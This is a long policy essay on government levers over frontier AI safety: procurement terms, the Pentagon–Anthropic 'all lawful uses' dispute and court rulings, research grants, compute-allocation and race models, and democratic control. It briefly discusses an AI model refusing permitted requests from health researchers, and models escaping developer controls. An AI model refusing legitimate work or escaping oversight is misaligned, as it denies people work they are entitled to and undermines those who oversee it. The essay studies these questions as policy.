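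Even a 1% share of a developer's sales could pay for some safeguards. At 40 cents of profit on the dollar, sales of $502 million yield about $200 million, ten times the $20 million cost of the tests. But a delay that cost the company 1% of its yearly profit would cancel that benefit. A government with a small share can therefore demand test results, records and prompt notice of accidents more easily than it can demand a later release. Those measures cost much the same however large the developer is, while a delay costs more as sales grow.

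Government agencies also influence what their contractors buy. Anthropic told the district court that the Pentagon's measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly through companies that work for the military. Anthropic had to show serious harm in the case, but its estimate still suggests that a government's influence through its contractors can be many times greater than its own spending would imply.

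### Terms that a buyer can set

A buyer can ask for a developer's test results or run its own tests. According to the district court, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before the military uses it. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't supervise the evaluation. These tests are a good way to find out whether a model suits the buyer's task, but the buyer has less reason to look for dangers to other people.

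Audit rights let the buyer inspect the developer's records and controls. A contract can grant these rights even where the law gives officials no power to investigate, as is the case for the California office that receives incident reports. The buyer still needs staff who can understand what they find, or an outside auditor.

Investigators can use logs to reconstruct what a system did, but the contract has to specify who keeps them. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. This protects military secrets, but it also means that only the military can detect its own misuse of the system.

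An incident clause in a government contract can cover events that California's reporting law may leave out, such as the Hugging Face attack. The clause could require the developer to notify the buyer within a day whenever a model escapes the developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. The public may never hear about the incident, though, because the notice goes to the buyer.

A right to human override requires a system that can stop and wait, and reviewers who know when to stop it. The agency usually has to pay for the reviewers itself. Reviewing 1,000 decisions a day for two minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is more than four full-time employees can do. An agency that bought AI to save on staff will be tempted to lay off the reviewers.

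The last important term is the ability to change supplier, because a threat to cancel has little effect if the buyer can't leave. Suppose a developer breaks a contract term and the breach costs an agency $50 million. If moving to another supplier costs $300 million, the agency will put up with the breach, and the developer knows it. But if the contract guarantees the agency its data in a usable form, and a second supplier already does some of the work, the move might cost $40 million, and the agency can credibly threaten to leave.

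### Purchasing rules in the United States and Europe

The Office of Management and Budget, the US president's budget office, tells federal agencies how to buy and use AI. The General Services Administration negotiates contracts that many agencies share. The table compares their rules with one state order and one European model.

| Rule | Main terms | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum M-25-21, April 2025 | For "high-impact" uses: tests before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal | Binds federal agencies, which had a year to comply or stop the use |
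| Memorandum M-25-22, April 2025 | Contract terms on testing, use of government data, and moving data and models to another supplier | Binds agencies in purchases they have put out to tender since October 2025 |
| Memorandum M-26-04, December 2025 | Language models must be truthful and ideologically neutral; sellers supply usage policies, model documentation and a way to report bad answers | Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures |
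| General Services Administration clause, March 2026 | A licence for any lawful government purpose; no refusals based on the seller's own policies; limits on training with government data | Published as a draft for comment |
| California Executive Order N-5-26, March 2026 | Sellers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights | Gave state departments 120 days to recommend certifications |
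| EU model contractual clauses for AI, updated March 2025 | Risk management, logs, human oversight and audits, with a lighter version for less risky systems | Voluntary |

M-25-21 and M-25-22 cover most terms a careful buyer would want, but they mainly address harm from an agency's own use of AI, such as a wrongly refused benefit. A developer could satisfy both without finding out whether its model helps people make biological weapons. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, where some of the most dangerous uses are.

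M-26-04 carries out a presidential order against what the administration calls "woke AI". It uses the same contractual tools as the other memoranda for a different purpose, and a later administration could change its definition of neutrality. Developers have only a weak reason to make expensive, lasting changes to a product to meet conditions that depend on one president's priorities.

The General Services Administration's draft is in tension with the other rules. Its limits on training with government data would protect the public, but its ban on refusals based on a seller's own policies could remove safeguards the developer built in. California's order partly responds to the federal approach by letting the state make its own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk.

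A town or hospital that has no AI lawyers can copy the European clauses into its contracts. The clauses follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a seller that complies with the Act can accept many of them at little extra cost. For the same reason, they probably add little pressure on sellers beyond the law.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The largest dispute so far over AI purchasing terms began when the buyer, the Pentagon, wanted fewer restrictions. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

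These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon was not worried about them at first. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

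That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written to address surveillance on the scale AI allows. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

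Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

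Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the justification for the designation, emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said "we are very close here."

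### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The table compares the results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
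| What the court found behind the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The government argued on practical grounds that a model might refuse to work during a military operation, leading to deaths. It pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that the company had suggested officials call to ask for exceptions to the limits. In a television interview quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael added that the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, which need to use AI for weapons.

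The government also made an argument about democracy. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, said a company can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." In its view, officials who answer to the public should decide how the country fights.

Anthropic replied that it had no veto, because it can't view, alter or switch off a model the military has installed, and the Pentagon tests each replacement before using it. The health researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model, and the company had worked with officials to resolve the problem. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

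Judge Rita Lin accepted most of this. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. She held that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but that it had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

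The appeals court was reviewing a broader law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and didn't require Anthropic to have had bad intentions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation, but the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

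Different statutes explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events about why the Pentagon acted. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court considered the Pentagon's procedural failures harmless, whereas Lin did not.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear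 the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Until the court acts, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The wider ban on doing business with the company remains blocked.

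### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

The Pentagon made its contract with Anthropic depend on removing two safeguards, both of them restrictions on how customers may use a model. This makes V negative in the accounting rule, because a developer that keeps the safeguards loses the sale. The direct loss was small for Anthropic. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of the company's estimated 2026 revenue. The designation threatened far more revenue because it put Anthropic's sales to defence contractors at risk.

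The difference between declining to buy from a developer and blacklisting it therefore matters greatly in practice. If a large developer loses only the contract when it refuses a term, it can keep a safeguard that it considers essential. If refusal can also drive away its other customers, the government can obtain concessions that it would never get through its own spending. A smaller company that earned a third of its revenue from defence might have given in before any court could rule.

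The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to other safeguards. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the government might now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, and any of these refusals might one day obstruct an official. Developers that hope to sell to the military therefore have a reason to train fewer refusals into their models, or at least into the government versions.

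Competition makes it harder for one company to refuse the government's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Dario Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", although OpenAI is a competitor of his company. A refusal by one developer has less effect on what the military can do than on which company supplies it.

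AFPI's argument about democracy has some force, since nobody elected Anthropic's directors. But a contract that officials negotiate in private is a poor substitute for public consent, and the people most affected by mass surveillance aren't parties to it. If Congress limited the two uses by law, the limits would apply to every supplier, and the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by switching companies.

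### Governments that depend on their suppliers

The dispute also showed how quickly an agency can come to depend on an AI system. Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, although he had called the company a danger to American troops. According to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC, the military still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. By April, officials were discussing how federal agencies could use Mythos, the company's new cybersecurity model.

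Some contractors could replace Claude more easily than others. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Other contractors had built Claude into their own products and, according to their trade associations, had to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

Cheap introductory offers can add to this dependence. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. At that price, the government can't threaten to withhold much revenue, while the developer gains users who learn its system and may later find it hard to leave. M-25-22's terms on moving data and models are meant to make switching between vendors easier in general.

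Keeping a second supplier ready costs money even in years when the government doesn't need one, but it protects the government if a developer raises prices, withdraws a model or goes bankrupt. It also makes the safeguards in government contracts easier to enforce. However, the Pentagon's case suggests that having several suppliers makes it easier for a government to find one that will accept bad conditions.

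### Evidence that private buyers follow

In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), the economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied whether public purchasing changes private markets. They compared Californian cities that required new municipal buildings to meet LEED, a green building standard, with similar cities that had no such rule. The rules did not apply to private builders, so the study tracked how many private developers sought LEED certification anyway.

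Private developers used the standard more in the cities with a rule, and more local building professionals obtained LEED accreditation. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that the public projects solved a coordination problem. Architects and contractors had little reason to learn the standard until clients wanted it, and clients hesitated to ask for it while few people knew how to meet it. A city that commissioned green buildings gave local firms a reason to learn, and private clients could then hire those firms.

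Cities that adopt green rules may have residents and businesses that care more about the environment, so private builders might have chosen LEED anyway. Simcoe and Toffel matched cities on observable characteristics and used several statistical methods to address this. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence than a simple comparison of cities, but weaker than a randomized experiment would provide.

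The US Navy's influence on reactor design is a less reassuring example of the same process. Public buying can spread a product that suits the government's needs but may not be the best or safest for everyone else.

In AI, as in the building trade, government purchasing could create expertise that private buyers also use. Few experts can audit a frontier model, and public contracts that required independent audits would give people a reason to learn how. Private buyers such as banks and hospitals could then hire the same auditors, even if the developer sold them a different model from the one it sold the government.

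In other respects, government purchasing is less promising for AI than it was for green building. LEED is a published standard with an outside certifier, so private clients could ask for the same certification that cities did. No test of AI safety is as widely accepted yet. Cities also bought from many local firms, which couldn't easily ignore a large customer. Frontier AI developers are few, sell worldwide, and may earn less than 1% of their revenue from government agencies.

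Government purchasing is more likely to spread safeguards that also help the customer, such as reliable logs, prompt incident notices and a way to stop an agent that is making mistakes. Private owners have their own reasons to want green buildings, which lower their energy bills and perhaps bring higher rents. But a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects people who never buy the model, so private customers have little reason to copy the government's demand for it.

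## Public funding and its conditions

When customers won't pay for a safeguard, a government may have to. It can fund research that developers neglect, or give outside researchers the computing power to do it. It can also attach conditions to subsidies and investments, or build public alternatives to private models.

### Research grants

Developers underfund some safety research because competitors can copy the results. A grant lowers C, the direct cost of a safeguard in the accounting rule. In the first example, a grant that covered the full cost of the tests would not make them worth running, because the four-week delay alone costs $100 million and the developer gains only $40 million. If a rule also made rivals wait, the delay would cost $30 million, and the same grant would make the tests worth running.

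Research that makes tests faster could achieve more. An equally effective test that took one week would cost the developer $30 million, with $5 million for the test and $25 million from the delay, so the developer would run it even without a rule or subsidy.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared its initial budget with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave to similar technical work the year before. Open Philanthropy is the largest charitable funder in the field and also Transformer's main funder. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international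 coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 per project, enough to fund a small team for a few years.

The government said that a second round of grants would open in the summer. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later reported that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Uncertainty about the next round makes it harder for universities to build permanent teams. It is also too early to tell whether the first grants have changed any developer's safeguards.

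Part of the money comes from the companies whose products the research is about. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects receive grants. OpenAI also argues that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. That is a good reason to fund them, but an institute that relies on developers' donations may find it harder to criticise those developers.

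Public money may also replace private spending. If a developer already planned to spend $15 million on tests that cost $20 million, a $20 million grant adds only $5 million of testing. The developer can then spend its own $15 million on anything, including making models more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* tries to avoid this by asking for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding," but applicants have a reason to claim that they need the grant. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities, research bodies and nonprofits, who are less likely than developers to have other money for the work. A government could pay companies only for safety spending above the previous year's level, which officials could check in the accounts.

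Another British programme aims to protect society from AI accidents rather than make models safer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting systems such as hospitals, transport and financial markets. This work could reduce harm from any model, including those developed abroad. But it gives developers no new reason to be careful, and might slightly weaken their existing reasons by reducing the damages they expect to pay.

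### A programme that changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million. Its researchers are developing languages for describing a system's surroundings and the requirements it must meet. An AI system could then produce a mathematical proof that a controller, such as software running a power grid, meets those requirements, and another program could check the proof. A regulator would no longer have to trust the developer's tests, although the proof would be only as reliable as the description of the surroundings.

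ARIA had planned to pay one team to develop the machine learning for this. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped selecting a team because it now expected commercial frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities without its help (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a shift toward practical uses, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some of the theoretical work continues, and the agency is accepting applications for cybersecurity research.

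The cancellation is a good example of a public funder declining to duplicate private spending, and it shows how quickly AI progress can make a research plan obsolete. A government may get more lasting value from funding methods for checking AI systems than from funding abilities that companies are already competing to sell.

### Computing power for outside researchers

Some safety experiments need more chips than a university can afford. Publicly funded computing lets more people look for flaws in AI systems, which raises the chance that someone will catch a developer's false claim. In the earlier example of a developer that broke its promise to run tests, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 20% was enough to make breaking the promise unprofitable.

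Public computing power doesn't give researchers access to a private model's weights or training records. They can study models with published weights in detail, but can usually only send prompts to others. When it announced its donation to the Alignment Project, OpenAI said that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on advanced models and large-scale computing. A public computing programme would therefore do more for safety if developers also had to give qualified researchers deeper access to their models.

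The Alignment Project offers computing along with its grants, including up to £5 million in cloud credits, the technology news site DIGIT reported when the project launched. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers computing time, data and access to models, and safe and trustworthy AI was among its first subjects. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot relied partly on contributions from technology companies, including developers whose models researchers might want to criticise.

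European public computing has a more commercial aim. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, reported in 2025 that the European Commission was adapting its supercomputers for AI, with at least 13 of the resulting centres, called AI Factories, expected to be operating by 2026. The Commission also announced a €20 billion initiative for "gigafactories" with 100,000 AI chips to help train very large models. A gigafactory could also run safety experiments, but only if someone reserved time for them.

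Even the European plan is small beside private investment. As of their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Public programme | Sum | Time the four companies would take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 26 minutes |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 57 minutes |
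| US research computing, 2023 estimate for six years | $2.6 billion | 31 hours |
| European gigafactories, as announced in 2025 | €20 billion | About 12 days |

The companies spend this money on buildings and chips that serve many purposes, so the table doesn't compare public and private spending on safety. It does suggest that governments will struggle to match developers in work that needs enormous computing power. Small grants are more useful for work that mainly needs skilled people, such as mathematics or designing better tests.

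### Where computing power for safety could come from

Developers own most of the computing power suitable for research on frontier models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines whether extra computing for safety should be taken from serving customers or from capability research. He uses the 18-month scenario from his work on risk ceilings, in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

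The developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator changes these shares to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible. The changes may not reduce the services customers receive over the 18 months by more than 11.5%, or delay any stage of development by more than a year.

If s is the share that goes to safety, the speed of learning compared with the start is

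½ + ½√(s/5%)

Half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing, because the developer can learn from models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated computing, with diminishing returns. Raising s from 5% to 14.8% makes learning 36% faster. By the end of the 18 months, the extra knowledge lowers the monthly risk by 43%, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75% to 58%.

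In that example, all the extra computing power comes from customers, whose share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Each unit taken from capability research instead would reduce risk about 25% more, because safety knowledge would have longer to build up before each stronger model arrived. But the developer would also take longer to finish that research and turn its research computers over to customers. Gan finds that customers are the better source if they can use more than 63.5% of all computing power after the handover. Below that share, capability research should contribute as well.

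In this case, the timing of safety research matters more than its source. The developer could put more than a third of its computing power into safety at the start, then gradually return to 5% by about month 15. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% at the same cost to customers. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a similar policy lowers it to 14%.

Company accounts don't settle whether to cut computing for capability research or for customers. Under the model, it is better to cut research if it uses more than 64% of computing, however much computing customers could use later. Gan's figures from Anthropic's share-offering filing show that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more is above the threshold, but it includes free users and the company's own use of its models as well as research. An estimate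 for OpenAI puts research at only about half in 2025, which is below the threshold.

Public money could be a third source. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on computing, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% would cost nearly $2 billion a year, more than 50 times the Alignment Project's first round. A government would need a large new source of revenue or a law that sets minimum computing shares for safety. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A 0.1% levy on the four companies' planned capital spending would raise $725 million, about 20 times the first round. But if chips were scarce, government purchases might take them from other users instead of adding to the supply.

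### When safety research makes models more capable

Some safety research also helps developers build stronger models. Training models on human ratings, for example, began partly as a way to make AI follow people's intentions, and it helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

Gan tests this objection by assuming that the regulator must choose fixed computing shares before it knows how safety research works. In the ten of his 13 scenarios where safety research doesn't advance capability, the best fixed rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the risk a fully informed regulator could achieve. The difference can reach 5.9 points if safety research does advance capability and customers can use the computing freed at the end.

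When safety research also improves models, it causes less delay and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would require more of it. This is a reason to measure how much the research improves models before cutting its funding. However, this reasoning covers only one developer under a regulator's control. When several developers compete, a discovery that improves everyone's models could also bring dangerous systems closer. Public funders can reduce this risk by preferring work with less commercial use, such as tests for hidden misbehaviour.

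### What a prize for leadership does

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing for commercial leadership. Without a regulator, each developer chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Finishing earlier improves its chance of leading the market, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses.

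A developer accepts another month of delay only if this lowers cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first part is 0.75%, three times the discount rate, because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second part, the effect of competing for the prize, is 7.5%, so the total is about 8.3%.

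If a rule sets the same research share for every developer, a reduction of only 0.25% is enough to justify a month's delay. When all developers slow down together, someone still wins the prize, so the industry as a whole loses only the value of getting its money sooner.

| Case | Computing in capability research | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
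| Three developers, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan chose the value of κ to make three racing developers put 50% of their computing into research, so their speed is an assumption, not a finding. Developers' payoffs also exclude sales made during development, which helps explain how research could fall almost to zero. The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule when the risk at full speed is 75%, but 69% when that risk is 25%. It closes less of the gap in both cases if Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it adds.

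The model suggests that a public reward for the first company to build an advanced system would enlarge the prize and speed up the race, even if the government attached some safety conditions. Paying every developer that finished without a catastrophe would make leading the race relatively less important. In the model, cutting π from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers research to about 8% of computing and the chance of catastrophe to 49%.

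But the payments needed to do this would total as much as the whole industry was originally worth. Taxing away two thirds of the prize for leadership would have the same effect on π and raise money. In practice, a tax office would find it hard to tell whether profits came from leadership or from a better product.

A smaller public prize for a safety method would avoid most of these problems. A government could offer $50 million for a faster safety test, pay only if it worked, and require the winner to publish it. The government would need to define success in advance, which is difficult when experts disagree about what a safe model is. University researchers would also need money to do the work before they could win, so grants would still be useful.

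Better safety research doesn't remove the incentive to race, either. If public funding made it 25% more productive and developers kept to their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But Gan finds that developers would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which would leave the risk at 66%. This would cancel about a quarter of the improvement, and up to a third with larger gains in productivity. The funding is still worthwhile in this model, but it would achieve more alongside a limit on speed.

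### Conditions on land, energy, loans and equity

Governments also help developers with land, electricity and finance, which can be worth far more than a research grant. If a developer must adopt a safeguard to get this help, the help adds to V in the accounting rule.

Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for a data centre, and a government guarantee lowers its interest rate from 8% to 6%. The guarantee saves the developer $200 million a year. If there is a 1% chance each year that the government has to cover half of the loan, the guarantee costs taxpayers $50 million a year on average. The developer's saving exceeds the $80 million net cost of the four weeks of tests, so the developer would run the tests once a year to keep the guarantee.

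Withdrawing the guarantee after a broken promise could bankrupt the developer and leave the government to pay its debts. A smaller penalty would be easier to use. If officials noticed every missed set of tests, an extra fee of $100 million for each would cost the developer more than the $80 million it saved.

A government can gain similar influence at little direct cost by offering faster grid connections. If a data centre would earn $1 billion in profit a year, connecting it six months sooner is worth about $500 million. But other users may have to wait longer for connections. The government also loses most of this influence once the centre has power, so it needs to write continuing duties into the original agreement.

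The United States briefly attached such terms to federal land. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centres, with conditions on security and on evaluating the national security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July. The order that replaced it offered loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives to large data centre projects without a comparable requirement to evaluate models. The Trump administration has instead used federal grants to press states over their AI laws.

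Owning shares doesn't guarantee influence. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, partly by converting grants into shares. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special rights to information. A government that wanted access to an AI developer's safety records would have to negotiate for that separately. As a shareholder, it would also profit from the developer's growth, which could make it less willing to delay a product.

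European support has focused more on who can use the computers. The AI Factories are meant to serve start-ups, smaller companies and researchers, which is a condition on access rather than on model safety. In February 2025, France announced about €110 billion in AI investment pledges focused on infrastructure, and the AI Now Institute's account of them mentions no safety terms. Britain's AI growth zones offer data centres easier planning and help with power, and the site selection criteria mainly concern land and electricity.

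Competition for investment helps explain why safety terms are rare. The AI Now Institute reports that OpenAI threatened to relocate if it didn't get enough support from the US government. The threat may have been a bargaining tactic, since moving a frontier developer would be expensive. New data centres, however, are easier to build elsewhere. Governments that compete for them could agree on a few common conditions so that none loses projects by asking for safety tests.

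A condition on one developer also leaves its rivals free to race. Gan finds that in the prize model, if a subsidy persuades one of three developers to slow to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the one a rule for all three would bring. Subsidy terms are therefore better suited to safeguards that work even if only one company adopts them, such as protecting model weights or letting inspectors in.

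Governments could require developers to publish research in return for support. In Gan's model, developers slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them publish every capability discovery immediately, because none can then get ahead. A subsidy to one company couldn't achieve this. Delayed publication would let a developer keep part of its lead, and foreign developers could also use the published discoveries. Publishing safety methods has fewer drawbacks, so it is a more sensible condition for ordinary grants.

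### Public AI models

A public model could give customers an alternative to private developers and let researchers examine every stage of its training. In September 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with public weights, data and training methods. Its largest version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion fragments of text. Training it took around 6 × 10^24 computing operations by a common rule of thumb, about a sixteenth of the threshold in American frontier laws.

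A model of this size can support research and some public services without matching the best commercial systems, but it has less influence on a frontier developer's safeguards. In the first example, the developer would run the tests only if competition from a public model put at least $80 million of its profit at risk. Enough customers would switch only if they valued the tests and considered the public model nearly as good.

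A public model could also serve as a second supplier, which would make a government's contract terms easier to enforce. For routine tasks, it wouldn't need to be the most capable model. But the government would have to keep paying for updates and staff, and a neglected model could become less secure than the private one it replaced.

A public developer that tried to reach the frontier could make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, adding a fourth competitor raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. The model assumes that the danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds its own danger instead, they may race less intensely, but Gan's calculations still show total risk rising for up to five developers.

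These results assume that the newcomer wants commercial leadership as much as the others do. A public laboratory could instead stay behind the frontier and concentrate on testing, reliable records and safety methods that anyone can copy. It would add less to the race, but customers who wanted the most capable model would still buy from private developers.

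## Democratic control over developers and over the rules

Somebody has to decide what people may do with a model and how much risk others must accept, whoever builds it. Making the model easier to control doesn't settle who decides. A perfectly controllable system does what its operator wants, and the operator may be a company that publishes nothing or an official who is accountable to nobody.

Better control over AI systems can even make abuse easier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that the US government's own staff restrain it. Soldiers and civil servants must obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have strong reasons to resist an illegal order. An AI system built to obey orders would have no such reasons, and a single system might eventually do the work of a whole department.

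### Questions that tests can't settle

Suppose a new model would give each of ten million customers $50 worth of benefits but, according to careful tests, has a one in a thousand chance of helping someone kill 100 people. The benefits total $500 million, and the expected loss is a tenth of a life, or $1.3 million at the value US transport officials assign to a life. A simple cost-benefit comparison strongly favours release, but the people at risk may not be customers, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. A technical standard can make the estimate of one in a thousand more reliable, but it can't establish whether a company may impose that risk on strangers.

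Decisions about how AI may be used raise similar questions. Engineers can measure how often a model picks the wrong target, but they have no special authority to decide whether a machine should pick targets at all. The Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated that question in private during their dispute.

Developers settle many of these questions themselves. OpenAI has long had a Preparedness Framework, and in May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields, and it covers models that only staff use. According to the coalition, the newer framework omits the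 commitment to stop and mostly covers models released to outsiders. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, so the state enforces a standard of acceptable risk that the company wrote.

### Hearings and subpoenas

A congressional committee can question executives in public and subpoena documents. The Justice Department can prosecute a witness who defies a subpoena, but it is part of the executive branch and may decline to. A committee can't fine a developer or block a release. Doing either requires a new law or action by an agency that already has the power.

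Testimony doesn't commit a company to anything, either. In May 2023, Sam Altman urged senators to require licenses for the most powerful models. Congress didn't, and two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Hearings affect a developer's incentives mainly by exposing information. Documents a committee obtains can show regulators, courts and customers that the developer broke a promise, making a penalty more likely. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, notes that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation that touches on Altman's business interests. More inquiries are likely after the Democrats' victory in November. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that some incoming committee leaders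 were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. If several committees each investigate part of a company, none may learn enough to write a good law.

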